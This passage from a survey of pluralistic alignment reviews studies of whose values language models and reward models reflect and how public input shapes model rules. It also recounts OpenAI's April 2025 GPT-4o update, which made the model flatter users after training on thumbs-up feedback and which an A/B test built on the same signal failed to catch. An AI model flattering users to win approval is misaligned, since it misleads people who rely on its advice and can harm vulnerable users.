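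Leaving out the default also means that each person's scores depend on very few choices. If the prompts divided evenly between the two dimensions, a participant saw about seven for each, and an American who chose the default 61% of the time had fewer than three left per dimension. If people picked at random among the other three answers, three times per dimension, about 63% would score 0.5 or more on a given dimension, and 40% would on both. If the lowest model scores were around 0.5, random choices alone would give a figure close to 41%. The participants probably didn't choose at random, but the 41% is weak evidence of how many people hold values that models neglect.

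The result also relies on GPT-4o's judgement. On answers the team had labelled, GPT-4o matched their labels 80–84% of the time on the traditional dimension and 88–91% on the survival dimension. A consistent error would shift all 21 models in the same direction and could make them look more alike than they are.

The pattern was weaker in other languages. In French, Italian and Portuguese, the models stayed mostly on the same side but were more spread out, while in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values. For example, when asked to introduce a paper on Wikipedia, a small Llama model praised civic engagement and inclusivity in English but stressed free access and saving time in Hindi. A model's apparent values can therefore change with the language of the request, and the 41% applies only to English.

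### Preferences for answers nobody was offered

The evidence about how developers choose candidate answers is stronger. Zhang and colleagues describe a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all the candidates are secular, a religious annotator can only pick the secular reply they like best. A reward model trained on that choice may learn something about warmth or length, but the data contain nothing about faith. Recruiting more religious annotators would not solve this, because they would choose from the same replies.

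Developers usually get candidate answers by running a model several times on the same prompt. A setting called temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is. Averaged over the models, four answers produced this way for the everyday prompts included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time, and at least one survival answer 30% of the time. Raising the temperature did not reliably help, since answers can be worded more randomly and still express the same values.

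The 15% is what a developer would see if each answer had about a 4% chance of being traditional:

1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 0.15

At that rate, the developer would need about 22 answers for a 60% chance of including a traditional one, far more than an annotator could reasonably compare.

The team instead told a model to write all four answers together and make them "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. Coverage rose from 15% to 60% for traditional values and from 30% to 53% for survival values, even though the instruction mentioned neither.

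To see whether this helps training, the team took the PRISM prompts and had GPT-4o choose the candidate answer that best expressed a given value. They trained two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on these choices, then had GPT-4o compare the trained models' answers with the originals'. The table shows how often the 8-billion-parameter model beat the original after direct preference optimisation. A result of 50% means that training made no difference.

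| Value the judge favoured | Ordinary answers from one model | Original PRISM answers from 21 models | Diverse answers from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

A model trained on ordinary candidates still won about two thirds of the comparisons for self-expression values, so Zhang and colleagues' claim that such training fails is too strong for those values. But training on diverse candidates did much better in every case, and asking one model for diverse answers was more useful than having 21 models answer independently. The experiment shows that a model can learn these differences, but it doesn't show that people would like what the model then writes, because GPT-4o both chose the training answers and judged the results.

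When a model is asked for diverse replies, its output also determines what counts as diverse. It might write a clumsy imitation of religious comfort, and a religious reader might then choose the secular reply because it is better written. That choice would be counted as a preference for secular comfort. A small exploratory study before the main survey reduced this risk by letting people write the answers they wanted, though this takes them much longer.

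The team then used diverse candidate responses to build a public dataset called Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The instructions told annotators to rely on their own opinion and ignore what the company might value, whereas OpenAI's contractors must apply the company's guide. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how much people disagree on each one.

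Recruiting a balanced group was difficult. Annotators over 55 had trouble with the software and needed help by video call, and 69% of those in India were men. Everyone needed some English because the instructions were in English. The team managed to select a group of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by education.

### Comparing people's rankings with a company's rules

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares people's preferences with the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. Each person ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts, which OpenAI had selected because the ideal answer seemed open to debate. Three of the answers were meant to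 represent different realistic opinions, and GPT-4o supplied the fourth.

OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers by applying the Spec, which participants did not review. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on fairness, objectivity and expressing uncertainty, and lowest on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

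The 80% figure measures agreement with GPT-5's reading of the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the Spec leaves room for interpretation and that the model had already learned from human preference data. The model might therefore agree with people because of that training and not because of the Spec. A developer could check this by having the same model rank the answers without the Spec and comparing the results.

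OpenAI's researchers used a language model to help turn the disagreements into proposed changes, and the company's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. According to the website LLMBase, one change clarified what the Spec allows in political discussion. Participants also showed substantial support for allowing more tailored political content, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale targeting of individuals. Participants supported allowing erotica for consenting adults too, which OpenAI postponed until it had done more research and product development.

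The refusal on political content is defensible. Someone who ranks a single persuasive message can't see what would happen if a campaign sent millions of them, each tailored to its reader. But OpenAI did not give participants that information and ask them to choose again, nor did it check its final proposals with them, so the study can't show whether they would have accepted the company's reasons.

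OpenAI had consulted the public before. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people that led to some changes, but acknowledges that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

### Asking people for their reasons

Rankings alone don't show why people preferred an answer, so *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) uses another part of the same OpenAI study. After ranking the answers to a prompt, participants rated six criteria from −10 (the answer should avoid this) to 10 (the answer should do this), and they could add their own. After removing unusable entries, the team had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, some written by participants and some generated in advance.

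The full dataset keeps criteria that conflict. On a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny (one man having several wives) in rural Senegal, participants on average gave positive ratings both to avoiding religious commentary unless the user asks for it and to including relevant Islamic context. A shorter version of the dataset keeps up to four highly rated criteria per prompt that are supposed to be compatible. For this prompt, the criteria are a neutral tone, cited economic advantages, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies, and none of them concerns religion.

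Deciding what is compatible also involves values. One prompt comes from a parent who wants help explaining to a child the family's beliefs about being gay. Under the short list, the model should use a neutral tone without personal opinions and also affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many religious parents would not consider that neutral. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short list often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

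To score an answer against the full list, the team multiplied each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, added up the results for the criteria the answer met, and divided the sum by the highest possible total. A criterion that one participant wrote and rated 10 therefore counts as much as one that 16 people rated 5 on average, because the fourth root of 16 is 2. A different rule would weigh a few people's strong feelings differently.

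The team tested the scores on 140 of the prompts with 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before. Participants ranked three answers: the earlier favourite, a version rewritten to meet more of the criteria, and a version rewritten only to be clearer and more helpful. When two answers had different scores, an individual preferred the higher-scoring one just over 60% of the time. But the scores matched the order in the crowd's combined ranking for about 75% of pairs.

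The second figure is higher because combining people's rankings removes most of their disagreement. Suppose that 70% of people prefer the same answer in every pair. Even a score that always picked the majority's favourite would match only 70% of individual choices. If it picked the majority's favourite in 75% of pairs, its accuracy on individual choices would be:

0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.60

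The same performance can therefore produce both results. The 75% figure is more relevant to a company choosing one default for everyone, and the 60% figure to a user who wants to know whether the score reflects their own taste. On the four original answers, the full list's scores matched the crowd's order in only 61% of pairs and the short list's in only 58%, although those answers differed from the later ones in several ways.

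Hitzig and colleagues recommend the criteria mainly for diagnosis and research, and warn that training a model to raise its score could lead to long, checklist-like answers. Mahmoud and colleagues found much the same problem when they strongly optimized a model for rubric rewards.

### Training a model on public input

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project trained a model on principles from the public. They recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and geography. They excluded people who had never heard of generative AI because an earlier trial without this filter had produced poor data.

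Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave. After 30 votes, they could add statements for others to vote on, which let them ask for things the researchers had not thought of. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The team removed duplicates and statements that were hateful, irrelevant or unclear, leaving 275.

They then divided participants into two groups according to how they voted, and scored each statement by multiplying the levels of agreement in the two groups:

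consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

A statement with 90% support in one group and 85% in the other scores 0.77. A statement with 98% and 55% scores 0.54, even though about three quarters of all participants would support it if the groups were the same size. The team set the threshold at about 0.72, so the first statement would pass and the second would fail. This rule prevents a large group from outvoting a smaller one, but it also excludes statements that only the smaller group supports.

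The team chose the threshold so that the public's constitution would have 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. They trained one model on each constitution using Anthropic's Constitutional AI method. According to Huang and colleagues, the publicly informed model showed less bias across nine social dimensions, and the two models did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, and helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, the publicly informed model tended to reframe the matter positively where the other model refused.

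The comparison is good evidence that the public's principles changed the model's behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the public wanted the new behaviour, because the team had no direct measure of how closely the model followed the principles. The PRISM results give another reason for doubt, since people's general principles did not predict well which answers they later chose.

### What agreement proves when the company sets the terms

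A company can change an agreement figure by choosing different prompts, without changing its model or its rules. Suppose people agree with a company's rules in 90% of cases about honesty and 60% of cases about politics. Overall agreement is 80% if two thirds of the prompts concern honesty and the rest politics, but 67.5% if only a quarter concern honesty. OpenAI chose its prompts to include subjects on which people might disagree, which makes its 80% more impressive than it would be on easy questions, but a different selection could still have changed the result noticeably.

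The choice of candidates matters just as much. Four answers form six pairs, and if one answer is plainly the worst, everyone will agree on the three pairs that include it. A set of rules that got those three pairs right and did no better than chance on the other three would still reach 75% agreement. OpenAI tried to avoid this by having a model write answers for several realistic points of view, but a participant whose view was missing could still only rank the answers given. The result depends on a model's idea of what people might want, as it does with candidates written to represent diverse values.

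The company also decides what to do with the answers. In the Anthropic study, a fixed formula determined which statements had enough support, so outsiders can repeat it with the published votes. The researchers still decided which statements were relevant and, for example, removed one asking the AI to report illegal activity because a constitution could not give the model that ability. OpenAI's reviewers had more discretion because they weighed participants' preferences against safety policy and the company's existing product plans.

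High agreement therefore shows that these participants find the rules acceptable when they choose among these answers. It doesn't show that they would have written the same rules, or that people who couldn't take part would accept them. The English-reading requirement is a particular problem because the Hindi results suggest that models can express different values in languages such a study doesn't test.

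An independent group could run a harder test by choosing the prompts and inviting participants to write some of the answers. The company would then show participants its proposed rules, explain why it rejected any of their requests, and ask them to vote again. If they still supported the rules, the company would have evidence that they consented to its decisions as well as agreed with its rankings.

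## Audits of the opinions that models and reward models favour

Researchers can also study whose opinions a model favours by using existing polls instead of recruiting participants. Polling organisations have asked the public thousands of questions and recorded each respondent's age, income, religion and politics. In an opinion audit, researchers put the same questions to a model and compare its answers with those of each group of respondents.

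### Measuring the distance from a group

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method that later audits have mostly followed. Its dataset, OpinionQA, has 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 American polls by Pew Research, along with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The prompt gives each option a letter. The researchers take the probability that the model assigns to each letter as its next token, leave out the option to refuse, and rescale the rest to add up to one.

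The options usually have an order, so a near miss should count for less than a complete reversal. The team therefore uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it moves. With N options, the match on one question is:

match = 1 − distance / (N − 1)

A score of 1 means the distributions are identical, and the team averages the scores over all questions. One Pew question asks how much priority the United States should give to protecting itself from terrorist attacks. The table uses invented percentages for that question's three answer options.

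| | Top priority | Some priority | No priority | Match with group A | Match with group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60% | 30% | 10% | | |
| Group B | 30% | 40% | 30% | | |
| A model | 20% | 70% | 10% | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| A model that answers at random | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| A model that always picks "top" | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 | 0.50 |

To turn the first model's answers into group A's, 40% of the probability has to move one step, from "some" to "top". The distance is 0.4, and the match is 1 − 0.4/2, or 0.80.

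The score is higher when a model reproduces the spread of opinion within a group. A model that always gives group A's most common answer, "Top priority", scores no better with that group than one that answers at random.

### The shift after human feedback

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. The opinions of all 60 groups were closer to those of the American public as a whole than any model's were. The base models, which had only learned to predict text, were closest to people who were politically moderate, had lower incomes, and were Protestant or Catholic. OpenAI's models tuned on human feedback were closest to liberal, well-educated people with high incomes. The table compares a base model, davinci, with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

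| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

In Santurkar and colleagues' table, the tuned model's score is lower for every group, so it moved away from all of them, though least from liberals. The paper nonetheless describes a substantial shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy people.

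The answers of text-davinci-003 did not match the spread of opinion in any group, because the model typically gave more than 99% of the probability to one option, while people in every group disagree with one another. For example, it expressed over 99% approval of Joe Biden. Its answers were close to the views of liberals and moderates when compared with only the most common answers in each group. Optimisation with a weak KL penalty could cause the model to put so much probability on one option.

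The favoured groups resemble the young, educated contractors who worked on InstructGPT. Santurkar and colleagues warn against concluding that the contractors caused the shift, because OpenAI has not disclosed the data or the workforce behind its later systems. AI21's feedback-tuned model behaved much like the base models, so feedback training doesn't always produce this shift.

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to countries. Its dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, draws on Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey. Here too, models' answers matched those of some populations more closely than others.

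### Models that look like evenly divided groups

A model that answers survey questions at random matches a group whose opinions are evenly divided better than a group whose members mostly agree. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, found that this explains many audit results.

"Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models" put 25 questions from a United States census survey to 43 language models. All the models favoured the option labelled A, so the researchers repeated each question with the options in different orders and averaged the answers. The base models' answers were then spread almost evenly across the options on every question, even one about whether the person had given birth in the past year, to which most Americans answer no. Tuned models' answers varied more, but GPT-4's were closer to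 the real census figures than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

Census questions ask for facts about a person, so a language model has no true answer to give, and an even spread of answers is arguably reasonable. The team's tests on opinion polls therefore matter more. On the polls used by Santurkar and colleagues and by Durmus and colleagues, models tended to match a group or country better when its answers were more evenly divided. Among Americans, the most evenly divided groups by income, ideology and religion were people with low incomes, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics, the same groups that the base models in Santurkar and colleagues' study had matched best. People over 65 and widowed people were the least evenly divided groups by age and marital status, and all nine models had matched them poorly.

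Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the shift after human feedback could also come from models' biases towards the order and labels of options. This is less certain, because Santurkar and colleagues had also reordered the options and reported that their results held. The 99% answers don't settle the matter, because a model can give 99% to one option every time and still look evenly divided on average if its choice depends on the order. An audit should therefore report how well random answers would match each group's, since a good match may otherwise be due more to the group's answers than to the model's opinions.

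### Reward models and less-educated Southerners

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, applied the method to seven open reward models, all released in 2023. Elle is concerned that training towards one average user may flatten differences between people's views, and cites earlier work by Ryan, Held and Yang on the unintended effects of alignment on global representation.

Elle had each reward model score every option as an answer to the question, then converted the scores to probabilities:

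P(option) = exp(score of option) / sum of exp(score) over all options

On questions built from the PRISM conversations, reward models' match with all respondents ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. The choice of reward model affected the match more than the choice of group did. These scores use a different distance measure from the one Santurkar and colleagues used, so the two sets aren't comparable.

The reward models ranked the groups in a more consistent order. On 493 OpinionQA questions, their rankings from best to worst match had an average correlation of 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Their best match was with people from the American South with less formal education, and people with incomes under $30,000 also ranked high.

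The reward model results seem to contradict the earlier finding about liberal, educated and wealthy people. One explanation is that that finding came from OpenAI's tuned language models, while none of the seven reward models came from OpenAI. Their results look more like those for the base models that Santurkar and colleagues tested, which were also closest to people with lower incomes.

The questions also differ, since Elle used about a third of OpinionQA. The reward models' rankings correlated at 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.42 for levels of education and 0.45 for regions. The result about less-educated Southerners therefore depends on education and region, on which the reward models agreed less.

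A third possible explanation is the conversion from scores to probabilities. Suppose two reward models rank the options in the terrorism question in the same order, but the second gives them scores that are much closer together.

| Scores for top, some and no priority | Converted to probabilities | Match with group A | Match with group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 67%, 24%, 9% | 0.96 | 0.71 |
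| 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 37%, 33%, 30% | 0.78 | 0.97 |

The first reward model appears to favour group A and the second group B, although both give the same answer the highest score. In the optimal-policy formula, the size of the gaps between scores matters as well as their order, although Elle argues that only the order matters for training. Dividing all the scores by ten has the same effect as making the KL penalty ten times stronger.

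If reward models give survey options similar scores, perhaps because such bare answers are rare in their training data, the converted probabilities will be nearly even and will best match the groups whose answers are most evenly divided. People with low incomes are one such group, so Elle's result may have the same cause as the results for base models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did not test reward models. A researcher could check this by testing whether a reward model that gives every option the same score ranks the groups in the same order.

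Elle's tests for stereotypes avoid this problem because they use only the highest-scoring option. In one item, a sentence introduces an Arab man, and the options call him a pacifist, call him a probable terrorist, or make no sense. Across many such items, two of the seven reward models favoured the stereotyped option, while at least three showed little preference among the options, even against the nonsensical one. A developer who chose between these reward models by overall accuracy could miss these differences.

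### Values inherited from the base model

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), Christian, Thompson and colleagues tested whether the values a reward model favours depend on the language model it was built on. They compared ten leading open reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama. They posed questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer.

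The team compared how reward models ranked two kinds of words that psychologists had classified. Agency words, such as "freedom" and "success", concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "family", concern relationships. Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, two reward models from one developer were trained on the same preference data, but one gave its highest scores to variations of "freedom" and the other to variations of "love".

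The Llama and Gemma reward models differ in degree. The ten highest-scoring tokens included on average 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama, compared with 5 communion words and no agency words for Gemma.

To find the source, the team compared the language models themselves. As in direct preference optimisation, they treated the log of the ratio between two models' probabilities as a reward. That ratio can be huge for tokens that neither model would ever write, so they weighted it by the average probability. With p for Gemma's probability of a token and q for Llama's, the score is:

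½ × (p + q) × (log q − log p)

A word whose probability falls from 60% in Gemma to 30% in Llama scores −0.31. A stray symbol whose probability rises a thousandfold, from one in a billion to one in a million, scores almost zero. When the team compared two small models this way, "Freedom" scored highest among 85,517 tokens, and "Love" scored lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models tested. The log probabilities of the small models' pretrained versions showed the same division between agency and communion, so the division began before any tuning.

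The team then built its own reward models from Llama and Gemma and trained them with identical settings and preference data. On about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between them narrowed early and then stopped narrowing. In other runs, it largely disappeared after about 100,000 comparisons, but reward models built from a third language model, Qwen, still differed from both at that point. A large gap remained between another team's reward models after more than 630,000 comparisons, although that team had used a method that preserves more of the original language model.

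A developer who builds the reward model and the chat model on the same base model can introduce the base model's values twice. Suppose the chat model initially writes about freedom in 60% of its answers and about love in the rest. If the reward model scores freedom 0.2 points higher than love and β is 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the starting odds of 1.5 by exp(2), which raises freedom's share to 92%. If the reward model scored both equally, freedom's share would stay at 60%.

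Christian and colleagues did not train chat models on these rewards, so they haven't shown that users would notice the difference. Their main tests used one-word answers, but they report similar patterns in earlier searches for answers of up to nine tokens.

### What comparisons and instructions can change

The same experiments are also evidence that comparisons matter. As training went on, the Llama reward model raised its scores for words such as "families" and the Gemma one for words such as "choice", so both were learning something from the data that differed from what they started with. Switching between two preference datasets made little difference, but a developer who deliberately selects comparisons for their values can have a much larger effect. In the five-country study, Llama models trained on choices that favoured traditional or survival values wrote answers that expressed those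 values much more often.

The closest evidence on the effect of developers' instructions comes from Anthropic's experiment with a constitution based on public votes. The experiment compared two models that differed only in the principles used to train them, so it isolated the effect of those principles better than an audit of a finished chat model could. The models handled contentious topics differently, but their answers to OpinionQA questions reflected similar political ideologies.

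All three sources can make a difference, but the experiments measured different things, so they can't show which source matters most. To compare them, a developer would need to train a chat model from every combination of two base models, two sets of comparisons and two sets of instructions, then ask all eight the same questions. Christian and colleagues accept that preference training works for style and tone. Inherited values may therefore have more influence on what consolation a condolence note offers than on how formally it is written.

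### Whether a poll predicts what a model will write

People who ask a chat model about gun control usually want an explanation, a speech or a letter rather than a multiple-choice answer. Santurkar and colleagues say it is an open question whether the opinions they measured would appear in such writing. Their results give a reason for doubt, because the feedback-tuned models refused multiple-choice questions as little as 1–2% of the time, even though developers train chat models to avoid taking sides on contentious issues.

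Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues raised a related objection in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024). According to Elle's summary, they found that current ways of measuring models' opinions produce refusals, invalid answers and answers that are inconsistent when the prompt's format changes. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues, who found that the probabilities a tuned model assigns to the option letters may not match the answer it writes out.

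Santurkar and colleagues cite studies by Perez and colleagues and by Hartmann and colleagues that used other methods and also found left-leaning views in feedback-tuned models. Both studies used contentious statements or political tests, so they are better evidence of a general political lean than of how the models will handle ordinary writing.

Elle's reply is to audit reward models instead, since they score every option and can't refuse. But the main problem remains. A reward model might score "abortion should be legal" above "abortion should be illegal", and score an essay that sets out both positions above either. A chat model trained on those scores would write the essay, and an audit that compared only the two statements would miss that preference.

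Audits can still show developers which differences between models to investigate in longer texts. But a model's answer to a poll question about whether religion is good for society doesn't show whether the model will mention heaven when it writes to a widow.

### Asking a model to answer as someone else

If a model's default opinions match some groups poorly, a user could prompt it to answer as a member of one of those groups. Santurkar and colleagues tried this for 22 groups on 500 contentious questions, using three kinds of prompt and counting only the one that worked best on each question. Even with this generous scoring, most models improved only modestly, and the differences in how well they matched each group remained. Elle tried the same kinds of prompt on reward models and found that they usually matched the groups better without one.

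Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested how models judge texts, which is closer to an annotator's work than answering questions about political opinions. They had 23 open models rate how polite emails were, how intimate tweets were and how offensive Reddit comments were, and compared the results with 43,402 ratings by people of known gender, age, race and education. Like Santurkar and colleagues, they used the Wasserstein distance to compare full distributions of ratings.

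One comment used a swear word to criticise new laws on women's bodies. Four men all rated it middling or mildly offensive. Of four women, two rated it not offensive at all, one gave it a middle rating and one rated it very offensive. The average rating was the same for both groups. Telling a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that the annotator was a man raised its match with the men's ratings from 0.76 to 0.91. Telling it that the annotator was a woman raised its match with the women's ratings only from 0.64 to 0.67, because the model put 84% of the probability on "not offensive at all", a rating only two of the four women had given.

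When given no profile, the models matched White and college-educated annotators best, and matched men and women about equally well. In the earlier audit, by contrast, base models were closest to people with lower incomes and less education. The group a model matches best therefore seems to depend on what it is judging, and its answers to a political poll may be a poor guide to whose judgements of politeness in emails it shares.

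Adding a profile had little effect on average in the tuned models, but it moved their ratings closer to those of majority groups and further from those of minority groups. The harm was greatest for ratings of offensiveness, where profiles that combined two attributes made it worse. A developer who used such prompts to make up for a shortage of minority annotators could get data that represent minority groups less well than the model's default ratings do.

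Occhipinti and colleagues found this pattern in tuned models but not in the base versions, and they identify instruction tuning as a possible source. The human data are limited because each text had only about six ratings, so a group could be represented by one or two people. The team checked its comparisons between groups by using a measure based on the most likely rating and by matching the number of ratings per group. More ratings per text would show more reliably how much the members of a group disagree with each other, which a prompt that names only the group does not specify.

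## What chat products in use have shown

People who use ChatGPT respond to the whole product: the model, its system prompt, its memory of earlier chats and any other recent changes by OpenAI. Their reactions show what happens when a standard of good writing reaches hundreds of millions of readers, but they are much harder to trace to a cause than the results of a training experiment. Companies change several things at once, and the explanations of what went wrong usually come from their own employees.

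### GPT-4o becomes a flatterer

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The original announcement, still in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), called the changes to the model's manner subtle, but users immediately disagreed. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reports that one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

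OpenAI then published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) later explained that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and that the weight of each signal affects the result. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

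An invented example shows how sensitive such a mixture can be. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give a frank reply or a flattering one. The primary signal scores the frank reply 0.3 points higher, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 0.5 points higher. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy behaves as follows:

| Weight on primary signal | Weight on thumbs | Advantage of the frank reply | Share of flattering replies |
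|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.14 | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | −0.10 | 73% |

Both signals and the annotators' judgments are the same in the two rows. OpenAI hasn't published its real weights, so the size of the actual shift is unknown.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also differ from the comparisons that contractors make. A user rates a single answer, with no second answer to compare it with and no guide that warns against flattery. Users also usually rate advice before acting on it, so someone can approve of encouragement to open a café and regret opening it a year later.

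How much the thumbs signal contributed to the sycophancy is less clear than most retellings suggest. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, whose newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, give a simpler account, in which OpenAI's teams found that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Neither account reports retraining the update without the thumbs signal, which would settle the question.

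### The checks that let it through

OpenAI had tested the update in four ways before releasing it to everyone.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good, but none used for launch decisions tracked sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Among the highest-scoring candidates |
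| Expert "vibe checks" | How the model feels to use | Some testers thought it slightly off |
| A/B test on a small share of users | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users liked it |

The A/B test was not independent of the model's training, although its use of real customers makes it look like the strongest of these. One of the things it measured was thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn favourable ones. If the model had learned to flatter because flattery earned thumbs-up clicks, it would do well on the test for the same reason. The gold model in the overoptimisation experiments was useful because training never optimised for its scores.

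The vibe check came closest to catching the problem, but accounts of it differ. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. Both could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. Either way, a few people who knew what OpenAI wanted from the model noticed a fault that the measurements missed, and OpenAI released the update because the measured results were good.

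Afterwards OpenAI promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good, to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily in how it uses feedback. That is harder than it sounds, because a company that measured long-term satisfaction by whether people come back could have made the same mistake. According to four employees, people in the A/B test were also more likely to return daily to the version that flattered them.

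Restoring the previous version of ChatGPT did not remove the sycophancy. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and the restored version, from March, was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT that year. These cases don't show how many of the crises a less agreeable chatbot would have prevented, but they make it hard to treat flattery as only a fault of style.

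### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and some felt that they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for them, and Altman admitted that the company had botched the launch (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*).

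OpenAI (2026) later explained that some paying users had wanted more time to move work such as creative ideation to a new model, and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. In the same weeks, a journalist in Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* judged GPT-5 clearly better than OpenAI's earlier models at creative writing, among other tasks. These views are compatible if one person wanted a finished story and another wanted a companion to think aloud with.

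OpenAI retired GPT-4o for good in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Users objected again, partly because they found the newer model's personality cold, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). If ChatGPT still had about 800 million weekly users, as the *Times* reported in November, 0.1% would be 800,000 people. The percentage is also a poor measure of how many people would have preferred GPT-4o, because users had to select it in place of the default, and anyone who never opened the menu was counted as choosing the newer model.

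The two backlashes are good evidence that people want different things from one assistant, but poor evidence of how many want each, because the people who complain loudly are not a representative sample of users. Some of them may have objected to a change in what they were used to, or to losing a tool without warning, and would have been just as angry if OpenAI had replaced a cold model with a warm one. The two groups may also overlap, since a user can find praise for a business plan ridiculous and still want warmth while grieving.

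OpenAI responded by giving users more choice. By late 2025 they could pick a personality such as "candid" or "friendly", and OpenAI added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. These settings can satisfy both groups on tone, but they don't determine what a friendly assistant should do when the user's plan is bad.

The pressure to please users came from commercial goals as well as from their votes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and that the memo linked to his message set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

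### GPT-5.2 and the cost of other priorities

At a developer town hall in January 2026, someone told Sam Altman that GPT-5.2's writing was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5's. Altman replied, "I think we just screwed that up." Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* quotes his explanation that OpenAI had put most of its effort into intelligence, reasoning, coding and engineering, and had limited capacity for anything else.

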